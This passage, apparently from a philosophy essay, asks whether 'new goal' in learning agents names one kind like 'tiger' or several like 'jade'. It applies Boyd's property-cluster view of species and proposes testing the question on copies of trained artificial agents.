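This explains the table better than the other two readings do. It doesn't require us to give up the single name, because features that can occur separately may still belong together. The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a biological species is a cluster of properties kept together by mechanisms such as interbreeding and common descent. A tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Learning might hold the features of a new goal together in a similar way. If an outcome has become a learned reward, that one fact would explain why an agent keeps pursuing it without the old drive, loses interest when the outcome is spoiled, and learns new ways to reach it. A habit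 would then lack part of this mechanism, and in an addiction a drug would have altered it.

"New goal" may name one kind of thing, as "tiger" does, or more than one, as "jade" does, depending on how often the features occur together. Researchers could test this by training several hundred artificial agents with different histories and copying each one. They would block the old preference in one copy, mark its target as finished in another, and spoil the new target in a third. If agents that passed one test nearly always passed the others, the single name would be worth keeping. If the results were unrelated, it would be better to report each one separately.
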